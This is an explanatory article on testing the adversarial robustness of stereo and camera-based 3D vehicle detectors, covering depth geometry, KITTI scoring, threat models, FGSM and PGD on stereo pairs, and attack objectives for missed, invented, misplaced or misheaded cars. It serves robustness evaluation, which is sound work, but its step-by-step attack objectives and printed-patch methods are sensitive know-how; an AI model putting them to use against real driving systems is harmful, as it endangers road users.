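# Adversarial robustness of camera-based 3D vehicle detection: missed cars, invented cars, and errors of position and heading

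## How a stereo detector places a car in space

Camera-based 3D vehicle detection estimates the position, size and heading of the vehicles around a camera from ordinary images. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems need this information to keep their distance, change lanes and brake in time. Many research systems get it from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance directly. Cameras are cheaper and give a much denser picture (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *DSGN*), but images don't record distance, so software has to infer it. A stereo detector does this using images from two cameras mounted side by side.

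Adversarial robustness is how well such a detector keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input. An alteration too faint for a person to notice can move a car by metres in the output, or remove it. How this happens depends on the steps that turn pixels into positions, which vary between detectors.

### The 3D box and the data behind it

For each vehicle it finds, a detector outputs a 3D box and a confidence score. The box gives the position of the vehicle's centre (x to the right, y down, z forward from the camera), its length, width and height, and its heading, or yaw, which is the angle at which it points on the ground plane. The user sets a threshold for the score, and only boxes above it are accepted.

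Most stereo detectors learn from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a VW station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, with a pair of colour cameras, a pair of greyscale cameras and a laser scanner on the roof (*Vision meets Robotics*). The published raw recordings date from five days in September and October 2011, all in daylight. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, reports that paid annotators drew the true boxes in the laser data with the camera images alongside. The labels give only a vehicle's yaw and assume zero pitch and roll.

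KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, and scores boxes separately in the image, in 3D and on the ground plane. Researchers submit their test results to a server that keeps the true boxes hidden. For their own experiments, they usually split the training images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. A predicted car box counts as correct in 3D if its IoU with the true box, the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover, is at least 0.7. The usual summary is AP3D, average precision in 3D, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and invented cars. KITTI reports AP3D for easy, moderate and hard cars, graded by their size in the image and how much of them is hidden or cut off.

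### Depth from disparity

Software first rectifies the two images: it warps them so that any point in the scene falls on the same row in both. What remains is a horizontal shift, the disparity. Put the left camera at the origin and the right one a distance B, the baseline, to its right. A point at sideways position X and depth Z lands fX/Z pixels from the centre of the left image and f(X − B)/Z pixels from the centre of the right image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Subtracting the second from the first gives the disparity d = fB/Z, and so

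Z = fB/d.

KITTI's cameras stand about 0.54 m apart, and the focal length for its object images is about 721 pixels. The focal length varies slightly because the team recalibrated after each day of recording; ForceQuell's forum question, *how kitti calibration matrix was calculated*, quotes a matrix with 718.856. The product fB is about 389, so a car has a disparity of 39 pixels at 10 m, 19.5 at 20 m and 9.7 at 40 m. If the disparity is one pixel too small at 20 m, the estimated depth is 21.1 m. The same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant cars, since depth error grows with the square of depth, as *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives.

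Depth also determines the other two coordinates. A point at horizontal pixel position u has X = (u − c)Z/f, where c is the image centre, and its height is calculated in the same way. A car that appears 100 pixels right of centre at 20 m is 2.8 m to the right. If the detector overestimates the depth of an off-centre car, it places the car too far along the line of sight, and so too far to the side as well as too far ahead.

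Depth is easy to calculate once the disparity is known. Finding the disparity is harder, because the software must decide which patch in the right image matches a given patch in the left, and paintwork, glass and reflections are hard to match. Geiger and colleagues removed windows and fences by hand from the reference data for KITTI's stereo benchmark because these regions were too ambiguous to score. Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, detectors with very different designs, show how much depends on where the matching takes place.

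### Stereo R-CNN

*Stereo R-CNN based 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Chen and Shen, 2019) extends Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that draws rectangles around objects in a single image, to stereo pairs. A network with the same weights for both sides turns each image into feature maps, grids of learned numbers that describe each patch. A smaller network then slides over the stacked left and right maps and tests template rectangles, called anchors, at every location. In training, an anchor counts as a hit if its IoU with the union of a car's left and right rectangles is above 0.7. For each hit, the network computes six numbers: a horizontal centre and width for the left rectangle, a horizontal centre and width for the right one, and a vertical centre and height that the two share because rectification aligns the rows of the two images. The rectangles therefore come out already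 paired. At test time, the best 300 pairs go on to the next stage.

For each pair the network refines the rectangles and predicts the class of the object, its size and its viewpoint angle. The viewpoint is the angle from which the camera sees the car, and it differs from the heading. A car that drives straight ahead in the next lane shows the camera some of its flank, and a car directly ahead that has turned slightly can produce exactly the same picture once cropped. Li and colleagues therefore have the network predict the viewpoint α and recover the heading θ from the position:

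α = θ + arctan(−x/z).

For the car 2.8 m to the right and 20 m ahead, the viewpoint angle and the heading differ by about 8 degrees. An error in the estimated position can therefore cause an error in the heading even when the viewpoint angle is correct.

The network also predicts keypoints from the left image alone. At most one of the 3D box's four bottom corners visibly projects between the left and right edges of the 2D rectangle, and this corner indicates how the car is turned. Two more keypoints mark the left and right limits of the visible part of the car.

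Ordinary geometry does the rest. There are seven measurements: the four edges of the left rectangle, the left and right edges of the right rectangle, and the column of the corner keypoint. There are four unknowns, x, y, z and θ, since the network has already predicted the length l, width w and height h. Each measurement gives one equation for one corner of the box. With the focal length divided out, the equation for the corner keypoint reads

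u_p = (x + (w/2)cos θ − (l/2)sin θ) / (z − (w/2)sin θ − (l/2)cos θ),

which is the sideways position of that corner divided by its depth. A standard iterative method (Gauss–Newton) finds the box that fits all seven best. If the camera sees only one side of the car, squarely from behind for instance, no corner appears in the middle, geometry cannot determine the heading, and the solver falls back on the predicted viewpoint.

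The resulting box looks right when drawn on the image, but its depth is still too inaccurate. The last step therefore refines the depth using the raw pixels. It takes the lower half of the car in the left image, between the two limiting keypoints, and searches for the depth of the box centre at which the corresponding patch in the right image best matches its colours. The estimated box already gives the depth of every pixel relative to the centre, so the centre's depth is the only unknown. The program tries 50 depths half a metre apart, then 20 more at 5 cm steps around the best one, and keeps the depth with the smallest sum of squared colour differences. It then solves for the box again with that depth fixed.

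This last step accounts for most of the accuracy. On KITTI's validation images, AP3D for moderate cars was 7.75 without the pixel alignment and 36.69 with it. Without the corner keypoint, the score fell from 36.69 to 30.29. Training needs no laser depth or true 3D positions, and its seven losses cover only the network's outputs. The solver and the depth search run afterwards and contain no trained weights. An attacker can therefore target both the rectangles, angles and keypoints that the network predicts and the colours that the depth search compares.

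### DSGN

The Deep Stereo Geometry Network of Chen and colleagues matches the left and right images over the whole scene inside the network, then detects cars in the result. It uses no 2D rectangles or separate solver.

A shared network extracts feature maps from both images, and the detector uses them to build a plane-sweep volume. For each candidate depth, say 20 m, it uses the disparity formula to shift the right feature map so that anything at that depth lines up with the left map, then stacks the two maps. The left and right features match where a surface lies at the candidate depth and differ elsewhere. Three-dimensional convolutions, which slide small filters through the volume, turn this comparison into a matching cost c_d for every pixel and depth.

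Earlier stereo networks sampled disparities at equal steps. Chen and colleagues sample depths at equal steps instead, because cars at 39 m and 40 m differ by less than a quarter of a pixel in disparity, so a disparity grid barely separates them. On the validation set, this change raised AP3D for cars of moderate difficulty from 45.89 to 54.27.

The estimated depth of a pixel is an average over all candidates, weighted by how well each of them matches:

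d̂ = Σ d · σ(−c_d),

where σ is the softmax function, which turns the negated costs into weights that add up to one. In training, a loss compares d̂ with LiDAR depth. DSGN needs the laser only for that purpose and runs on cameras alone afterwards, but the training signal matters a great deal: without it AP3D fell to 38.48.

So far the volume has the shape of the camera's view, a pyramid in which near cars look stretched. DSGN resamples it into a regular block of space, using the same formulas for X, Y and Z as above. The block extends 30.4 m to either side and from 2 m to 40.4 m ahead, in cells of 20 cm. Further layers compress the height to produce a map of the ground seen from above. At each location on this map the network places 3D anchor boxes of several orientations, scores them, and corrects their position, size and heading. Where several accepted boxes overlap, the network keeps only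 the highest-scoring one, since two cars should not occupy the same space.

Every operation up to the scored boxes is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change any output. Training depends on this property, as do attacks that compute their changes from the model's gradient.

Accurate depth helps DSGN less directly than one might expect. Among detections that overlapped a real car, the correlation between the share of pixels with good depth and the quality of the box was at most 0.45. The layers after stereo matching evidently make up for some depth errors. Chen and colleagues measured this on ordinary images, so it is unclear whether those layers can also make up for errors an attacker has chosen to defeat them.

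### One camera, and six

A single-camera detector has no disparity, so it must judge depth from appearance, mainly from size. A car 1.5 m high at 20 m covers about 54 rows of a KITTI image. If the network assumes that height for a 1.65 m car at the same distance, it places the car at 18.2 m. *StereoDETR* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists ways designers have tried to reduce such errors, including predicting an object's height together with the likely error, combining several depth estimates, and learning a coarse depth map. MonoDGP, the most accurate single-camera detector in the paper's comparison, reached an AP3D of 22.50 for moderate cars on the validation set. Replacing its depth estimates with the true values raised this to 52.82, which shows that depth was the main limit on its accuracy.

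Multi-camera detectors cover the full circle around the vehicle. Their usual dataset is nuScenes, whose six cameras point in different directions and, unlike KITTI's, form no stereo pairs. Most of these systems are bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors, which convert the images into one map seen from above and find objects in it. Some predict a range of likely depths for each pixel and spread its features along the line of sight accordingly. Others start from the cells of the map, calculate where each cell would appear in each camera, and collect the features found there. DSGN also produces a bird's-eye map, but from a stereo pair. Neighbouring nuScenes cameras overlap only at the edges of their views, so for most vehicles the depth has to come from appearance or from earlier frames. An ablation by Chen and colleagues suggests how much a second view helps. With features projected straight into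 the 3D grid and laser supervision in both cases, their network scored 13.66 from one image and 42.57 from two.

### Stereo detection in 2025 and 2026

DSGN takes about 0.7 seconds per image pair, too slow for traffic, so recent work has aimed at speed, with designs that do much less matching. StereoDETR runs a transformer, a network built on attention between parts of the image, over the left image only, and this branch predicts everything except depth. A light second branch compares left and right features at reduced resolution and outputs a coarse depth map. The detector reads each car's depth from a single point on that map. The first branch places this point on the visible part of the car, to avoid reading the depth of a nearer vehicle in front. Mu and colleagues report that StereoDETR takes 17.6 milliseconds per pair.

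*DDStereo* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this layout and adds a second decoder, which uses the disparity features alone and predicts only whether an obstacle is present. This decoder is meant to find things absent from the training labels, such as debris or animals, and it raises the processing time to 24 milliseconds.

The table gives AP3D for cars on KITTI's test server at an IoU of 0.7, as the two papers print it.

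| Detector | Training data | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDGP | one camera | 26.35 | 18.72 | 15.97 | 22 |
| Stereo R-CNN | stereo images | 47.58 | 30.23 | 23.72 | 200 |
| DSC3D | stereo images | 66.46 | 42.54 | 34.04 | 110 |
| StereoDETR | stereo images | 59.45 | 41.17 | 35.13 | 17.6 |
| DDStereo | stereo images | 62.44 | 43.97 | 36.16 | 24 |
| ESGN | stereo images and LiDAR | 65.80 | 46.39 | 38.42 | 60 |
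| DSGN | stereo images and LiDAR | 73.50 | 52.18 | 45.14 | 670 |
| StereoDistill | stereo images and LiDAR | 81.66 | 66.39 | 57.39 | 400 |

The times were measured on different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. The DDStereo paper says that its detector beats all existing stereo methods on moderate and hard cars, but its own table lists ESGN above it on both. The claim holds if detectors trained with laser data are excluded, and the StereoDETR paper puts ESGN in that group. DSGN, a 2020 detector also trained with laser data, is still much more accurate than the fast newer detectors.

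KITTI is also a relatively easy benchmark. On Argoverse, another driving dataset with stereo pairs, DDStereo reached an AP3D of only 25.74 for moderate cars, even though the required overlap was 0.5 instead of 0.7. A detector with that score makes many mistakes without any attack, and a tester has to measure those first.

### Adversarial perturbations and four kinds of error

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone has computed in order to make the model err. Write I for the stereo pair and δ for the change, so that the detector receives I + δ. A budget ε limits the size of the change, most often by the rule that no single value may move by more than ε:

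|δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel and colour channel i.

With ε = 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, each red, green or blue value may change by at most 4, which is hard to see. DSGN's input contains about 2.9 million of these values across the two images, and an attacker can choose whether each one rises or falls so that their small effects add up. The standard methods choose the changes by following the model's gradient, in one step (FGSM) or many (PGD). In a patch attack, the attacker may change only a small region of the image but can give it any colours.

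Such changes can cause four kinds of error. A missed car is a real vehicle for which the detector outputs no accepted box. An invented car, or ghost, is an accepted box where there is no vehicle. In a position error, the box belongs to a real car but its centre is in the wrong place, usually too near or too far. In a heading error, the box is in the right place but points the wrong way, by anything from a few degrees to half a turn.

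## Choosing the attacker and computing the perturbation

A robustness test starts with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows about the detector, which pixels they can change, and by how much. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a set S of allowed perturbations, from which the attacker may pick any member. For faint changes to the whole image, S contains every perturbation within the budget ε, and for a patch it contains every possible colouring of one small region. A robustness score applies only to the set S used in the test, so a detector that withstands ε = 2 may still fail at ε = 4 or against a patch.

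### Attackers with and without the model

A white-box attacker has the detector's code and weights and can compute the gradient of any output with respect to any pixel. This is realistic for many research detectors because anyone can download their weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have this access. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the methods such an attacker can use. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a different model and tries it on the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target and tracks the changes in its confidence scores. If the target returns only its final decisions, the attacker must rely on those in a decision-based attack.

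Score-based attacks on stereo detectors are slow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) runs Square Attack, a common score-based attack, with 5,000 queries per image. At DSGN's speed, that many queries would take almost an hour per stereo pair, and about five months for KITTI's validation set on one graphics card. A white-box attack of 100 steps takes a few minutes per pair.

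White-box tests come closest to the detector's true worst case. Black-box tests show what an outsider could do, and these attacks usually do less damage. The most robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box transfer attacks. The second figure is higher partly because the attacker lacks the network's weights, so a tester who reports only that figure is counting protection that would be lost if the weights leaked.

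### Whole images, patches and universal patterns

To change every pixel, an attacker must intercept and alter each image between the camera and the detector. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who taps into the self-driving system. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) concedes that altering camera images in real time is difficult, but tests such attacks anyway because an intruder might have full access and because the results reveal weaknesses in the detector. Someone with that much access could probably do harm more directly, for instance by overwriting the list of detected boxes. Whole-image perturbation is therefore most useful as a worst-case test of how far the output can move when the input hardly changes, rather than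 as a forecast of attacks on roads.

An attacker who uses a patch needs no access to the car's electronics. They can print it as a poster, like the road-coloured ones in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), or cover a whole car with a pattern, as in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026). Most tests begin by pasting the patch into the images digitally. With a stereo pair, the tester must paste it into both images, at positions that a real object could produce. On KITTI, the two positions of a patch 15 m away differ by 26 pixels, a shift called the disparity. Zhang and colleagues drew the two positions only from pairs with a physically possible disparity. They trained one patch, with a radius of at most 38 pixels, over many images, positions and rotations.

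A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on images the attacker has never seen. A perturbation computed for one image is stronger, but it is useless for the next frame unless the attacker can recompute it while the car is driving. Per-image tests therefore show how fragile the detector is, and universal tests show whether an attacker could prepare a pattern in advance and reuse it.

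A patch also lowers the score simply by hiding part of the car, so Xie and colleagues ran a control with a random pattern of the same size. They trained a universal patch on nuScenes against PGD-Det, a single-camera detector unrelated to the PGD attack, and tested it on KITTI. The detector's score for moderate cars was 54.5 without a patch, 44.4 with the random pattern and 37.2 with the trained one. More than half of the loss therefore came from covering the car rather than from the trained pattern.

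The last choice is how long the attack lasts. Stereo R-CNN and DSGN process each stereo pair separately, so the attack's duration matters only for later software, such as a tracker that uses detections from earlier frames. Some multi-camera detectors combine several frames internally. Xie and colleagues found that clean earlier frames weakened an attack on the current frame, but when they attacked every frame, BEVFormer-Base did slightly worse with its memory of earlier frames than without it. A one-frame attack represents a brief disturbance, but a printed patch stays in view for seconds, so tests of patches should cover consecutive frames.

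### FGSM and PGD for a stereo pair

After fixing S, the tester looks for the δ in S that maximises an objective J. J can be the detector's training loss, which rises as the output moves away from the true boxes, or something more specific.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), treats J as a straight-line function of the pixels near the original image:

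J(I + δ) ≈ J(I) + Σ g_i δ_i,

where g_i is the derivative of J with respect to pixel value i. Each term of the sum is largest when δ_i is as big as the budget allows and has the same sign as g_i. For a stereo pair this gives

δ_L = ε · sign(∇_L J) and δ_R = ε · sign(∇_R J),

with ∇_L and ∇_R the gradients with respect to the left and right image. The predicted rise in J is ε times the sum of all |g_i|. Over DSGN's 2.9 million input values, an average |g_i| of one millionth and a budget of 4 give a rise of almost 12.

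*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed, with no claim to find the best perturbation. The straight-line approximation soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

1. Fill δ_L and δ_R with random numbers between −ε and ε.
2. Run the detector on (I_L + δ_L, I_R + δ_R) and compute J and its gradients for both images.
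3. Add α · sign(∇_L J) to δ_L and α · sign(∇_R J) to δ_R, where α is the step size.
4. Cut every value of δ_L and δ_R back to the range from −ε to ε, and further if a pixel would otherwise leave the range from 0 to 255.
5. Go back to item 2 until N steps are complete, and keep the pair with the highest J so far.
6. Start again from new random numbers several times, and keep the best result of all.

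Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020), in *Stereopagnosia*, and Sun, Rao and colleagues, in *Counteracting Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, use separate perturbations for the left and right images, with the same ε for both. The published formula of Zhang and colleagues adds a single δ, the size of one image, to both. A shared perturbation falls on the same columns in both images, so it has zero disparity and is only one special case of what an attacker could do. A worst-case test should let the two perturbations vary independently. Setting one of them to zero models an attacker who reaches only one camera. Wong and colleagues report that this still disturbs stereo matching, though less than perturbing both images.

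The clipping in item 4 must apply to the accumulated perturbation. The formulas in *Stereopagnosia* and in Zhang and colleagues' paper apply it to each single step, which has no effect when α is smaller than ε. The actual limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is therefore the step size times the number of steps, which ranges from 0.4 for one small step to 4 for four large ones.

The units of ε need the same care. Xie and colleagues set ε to 5. The largest budget in *Stereopagnosia* is 0.02, presumably on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which would also be about 5 levels out of 255. Sun and colleagues used 0.7 and 2. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so if Zhang and colleagues' 0.4 is on the 0–255 scale, saving the attacked images would round the perturbation away. Yet this setting cut DSGN's AP3D by more than half, so either the scale was different or the attacker would have to add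 the perturbation after software has converted the images to fractional numbers. A tester can check which errors survive by saving the attacked image pair as ordinary image files, reloading them and rerunning the detector.

### One PGD update by hand

This example uses ε = 4 and α = 1 and shows five pixel values partway through a run. The gradients are invented but plausible.

| Pixel value | Original | δ before | Gradient | δ after the step | δ after the limits | New value |
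|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first | 120 | +3.5 | +0.020 | +4.5 | +4 | 124 |
| Left, second | 87 | −1 | +0.003 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| Left, third | 254 | +0.5 | +0.011 | +1.5 | +1 | 255 |
| Right, first | 118 | −3 | −0.015 | −4 | −4 | 114 |
| Right, second | 90 | +2 | −0.008 | +1 | +1 | 91 |

The budget stops the first perturbation at +4, and the third value stops at 255, the brightest possible colour. Earlier steps gave the second value a negative perturbation and the last a positive one, but their gradients now point the other way, so PGD starts to undo these changes. FGSM cannot do this because it takes only one step. A gradient of 0.003 moves its pixel by a full step, just as one of 0.020 does, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying each gradient by its change in δ and summing over these five values gives a predicted rise in J of about 0.04.

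### An objective for each error

Most published attacks on stereo detectors maximise the whole training loss, as Sun and colleagues did, and Zhang and colleagues in their whole-image attack. This lowers AP, but the tester can't choose which error occurs. To find out how easily each of the four errors arises, the tester needs a separate J for each.

For a missed car, the objective should push the car's confidence score below the acceptance threshold. If the attack suppresses only the best of several overlapping boxes, the next takes its place, so J has to cover the whole group K of candidates on the car:

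J_miss = Σ log(1 − s_k), summed over all k in K,

where s_k is the score of candidate k. For an invented car, one successful candidate is enough. The tester picks an empty spot, preferably one that matters for driving, and raises the score of a candidate b there:

J_ghost = log s_b.

Zhang and colleagues similarly chose the ghost boxes they wanted in advance, then optimised their patch to minimise the detector's loss, treating those boxes as ground truth.

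If J_miss is the training loss for a true car, −log s, the attack gives little weight to confidently detected cars. At a score of 0.999, the derivative of −log s with respect to the raw score (the number that the network turns into s) is only −0.001, while that of log(1 − s) is −0.999. This makes little difference for a single car, since PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. In a scene with ten cars, however, the gradients add up, and the uncertain cars outweigh the confident ones, which stay detected. In extreme cases the computer rounds the small gradient to zero and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein observed this in an image classifier, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked until they scaled the raw scores down.

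Xie and colleagues instead attack the class label by raising the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for every object. If the detector then reports a car as a pedestrian, the car counts as missed in the scores, although the driving software still receives a detection there. Mislabeled cars and undetected cars therefore need separate counts.

For a position error, the plain objective is the distance between the predicted centre and the true one:

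J_pos = |x̂ − x| + |ŷ − y| + |ẑ − z|.

This mostly enlarges whatever error the detector already makes. For example, a box that is slightly too near moves nearer. To test both directions, the tester runs one attack with J = ẑ − z, which pushes the predicted car farther away, and one with J = z − ẑ, which pulls it closer. Both objectives should also include a term that rewards a high score, because otherwise the box may fall below the score threshold and the attack would produce a missed car instead of a position error.

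These objectives work directly on DSGN, which is differentiable from pixels to boxes, but not on Stereo R-CNN, which computes the position outside its network. An attack on Stereo R-CNN's training loss can shift the left and right rectangles so that the car seems further away, but the depth search then compares the raw colours of the two images and may correct the mistake. To prevent that, the attacker would also have to make the colours match better at the wrong depth than at the right one. An attacker can also cause position errors by attacking the stereo matching itself, for instance by making the features of the left and right images less alike, as in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024).

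Heading is an angle, so a simple difference misleads: 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction. The cosine avoids this:

J_head = 1 − cos(θ̂ − θ).

A heading objective that is zero for a correct heading and largest for an error of half a turn also has zero slope at a correct heading, so an attack on an accurate detector starts with almost no gradient to follow. Aiming for a heading a quarter turn from the true one avoids this, because J = cos(θ̂ − θ − 90°) is steepest when the prediction is correct. In Stereo R-CNN, the heading depends on the estimated position, so an attack can also change θ̂ by moving the box sideways. To isolate heading, the tester subtracts a multiple of the position objective J_pos from the heading objective, which penalises any movement of the box.

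Published localisation attacks don't separate these errors. Xie and colleagues add the errors in position, orientation and velocity and maximise the total. An error of one metre therefore counts as much as one unit of orientation or one metre per second, and the attack increases whichever errors raise the sum fastest. This gives little control over any one error. In their FGSM results, the attack on class labels caused a larger average heading error than the localisation attack for two of the five detectors. A tester can't use such figures to judge how hard it is to reverse a car's predicted heading while leaving its predicted position unchanged.

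### How a weak attack flatters a detector

A successful attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may be weak. In *Stereopagnosia*, the stereo matching network AANet got 1.33% of pixels wrong on clean images. Random noise within the budget made almost no difference, so a tester who stopped there would have called the network robust. One step of FGSM at ε = 0.02 raised the error to 42%, and 40 steps of an iterative version raised it to about 87%.

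The published attacks on stereo detectors use few steps. Sun and colleagues ran PGD for two steps. With ε = 2, Stereo R-CNN's AP2D for moderate cars fell from 91.09 without an attack to 60.49 under FGSM and 43.11 under two-step PGD, and more steps might have lowered it further. Zhang and colleagues stopped at four steps. Both sets of scores are best read as upper limits on the detectors' robustness. Xie and colleagues took up to 50 steps, but with a budget of 5 they moved each pixel by only 0.1 per step, so after ten steps a pixel had moved by at most 1 from its starting point. Their headline scores average over short and long runs, and so understate the effect of the longest attacks.

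The first remedy is to add steps until J stops rising, and the second is to restart from several random points. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations. But Croce and Hein later found that PGD with a fixed step size can level off well below the highest loss it could reach, and that a thousand steps don't help if the step size is wrong.

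AutoPGD adjusts the step size as it runs, so the user sets only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement in each update. At fixed checkpoints (after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps in a run of 100), it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint increased J, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best J has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found.

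Croce and Hein combined two versions of AutoPGD with two other attacks, one of them Square Attack, into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 classifiers. They measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. On 43 of the models, the best version of fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and AutoPGD with the same loss left 54.00%. With a loss built from differences between raw class scores, AutoPGD left 48.53%. Changing the objective lowered accuracy far more than changing the step schedule, so someone testing a 3D detector should work on the objective J first.

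AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark for classifiers (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026), but it doesn't run on detectors without modification. Xie and colleagues used only its AutoPGD component, with 10 steps and a first step of 0.2ε, a tenth of the prescribed size. Even this cut the average precision of PETR, a multi-camera detector, to 0.0094 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0710 after FGSM.

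Some checks can reveal a faulty attack without running a stronger one. With ε = 128 an attacker can turn every pixel the same grey, and no detector can find cars in a grey image. If the detector still does well at that budget, the attack is broken. Another warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds where the white-box attack fails, as in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). This can't happen if the white-box attack works properly, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information. Typically the gradient is useless, perhaps because the defence adds random noise or contains a step that can't be differentiated, but other attacks can still exploit the weakness.

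Xie and colleagues' tables show this sign. They trained a universal patch on each of seven detectors and tried every patch on all seven. On five of them, the patch trained on FCOS3D, a single-camera detector, did more damage than the detector's own patch. PETR's average precision was 0.2515 with a random pattern, 0.1236 with its own patch and 0.0683 with the one from FCOS3D. Xie and colleagues attribute the weak effect of patches on two of the detectors, BEVDet and BEVDepth, to lower susceptibility, but poor training of those patches could equally explain it.

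Testing with several different attacks is more reliable than testing with one, if the tester combines them correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the most damaging attack on each image and then averaging, rather than reporting the attack that does the most damage on average. AP can't be averaged over images this way because it ranks the boxes from the whole dataset together. The tester can instead choose the worst version of each image by a simpler count, such as the number of missed cars, and compute AP once on the chosen images.

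If the detector includes a defence, the attack has to take it into account. *Obfuscated Gradients* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If it discards cars whose left and right rectangles disagree, the attacker adds a term to J that rewards agreement. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

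*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist for evaluations but warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that a defence can show none of the five symptoms researchers often use to detect useless gradients and still appear robust because of bad gradients. Sun and colleagues tested their defence for stereo detectors only against FGSM and two-step PGD, so an adaptive attack on it would be the natural next experiment.

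## Scoring the four kinds of error

Testers measure the damage from an attack by comparing the detector's predicted boxes with the true boxes. They first decide which predicted box belongs to which real car, and the matching rule they use can change the type of error they record. For example, a box placed a metre too far away may count as a position error under one rule but as a missed car plus an invented one under another.

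### Overlap

KITTI matches boxes by their intersection over union,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A is the predicted box, B the true one, and the bars stand for area or volume. AP2D compares the rectangles around the car in the image, APBEV the footprints on the ground, and AP3D the whole boxes. For cars, the IoU has to reach 0.7 in all three.

Consider a car 4.0 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a predicted box that is perfect except for a shift of s metres along the car's length. The two footprints share 4 − s metres of length and together span 4 + s, so

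IoU = (4 − s)/(4 + s),

which falls to 0.7 at s = 0.71 m. A sideways shift reaches the same limit at only 0.28 m, because the car is much narrower than it is long. If the car is driving straight ahead of the camera, the 0.71 m is an error in depth. At 20 m, a disparity error of two thirds of a pixel produces it, and at 40 m a sixth of a pixel does. A car crossing the road at 20 m has its width along the line of sight, so about a quarter of a pixel is enough.

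AP3D is stricter than APBEV because it also depends on height. If the box is half a metre too far forward and 10 cm too high, its ground-plane IoU is 0.78 and its 3D IoU is 0.69, so it passes the APBEV test but fails the AP3D test.

Overlap is a poor measure of heading error. A predicted box turned 10 degrees about its centre from the true box still has a ground-plane IoU of 0.80, and the IoU falls to 0.7 only when the turn is between 16 and 17 degrees. At 180 degrees the two boxes coincide and the IoU is 1, so a detector that reports every car as pointing backwards can have a perfect AP3D.

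The evaluation program described by Geiger and colleagues assigns boxes to true cars starting with the largest overlap, and counts any further box on the same car as a false positive. A box that has slipped by 0.8 m matches nothing, so it counts as both a missed car and an invented one. A tester can't tell from AP3D alone whether an attack moved the cars or hid them and added others.

KITTI also leaves some boxes out of the count. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) defines easy cars as at least 40 pixels high in the image, fully visible and at most 15% cut off by its edge. Moderate and hard cars need only be 25 pixels high, and can be up to 30% and 50% cut off, respectively. A car 1.5 m high is 40 pixels high at about 27 m and 25 pixels high at about 43 m. Detections below the minimum size, or in areas that the annotators marked as "don't care", do not count as false positives,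 so an attack does not lower the detector's score by making it invent cars too far away to reach that size.

### Average precision

To compute AP, the program sorts all predicted boxes in the dataset by confidence score and works down the list. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a real car, and recall is the share of all real cars found so far. AP estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. Padilla, Netto and da Silva point out in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that different ways of interpolating this curve give different AP values.

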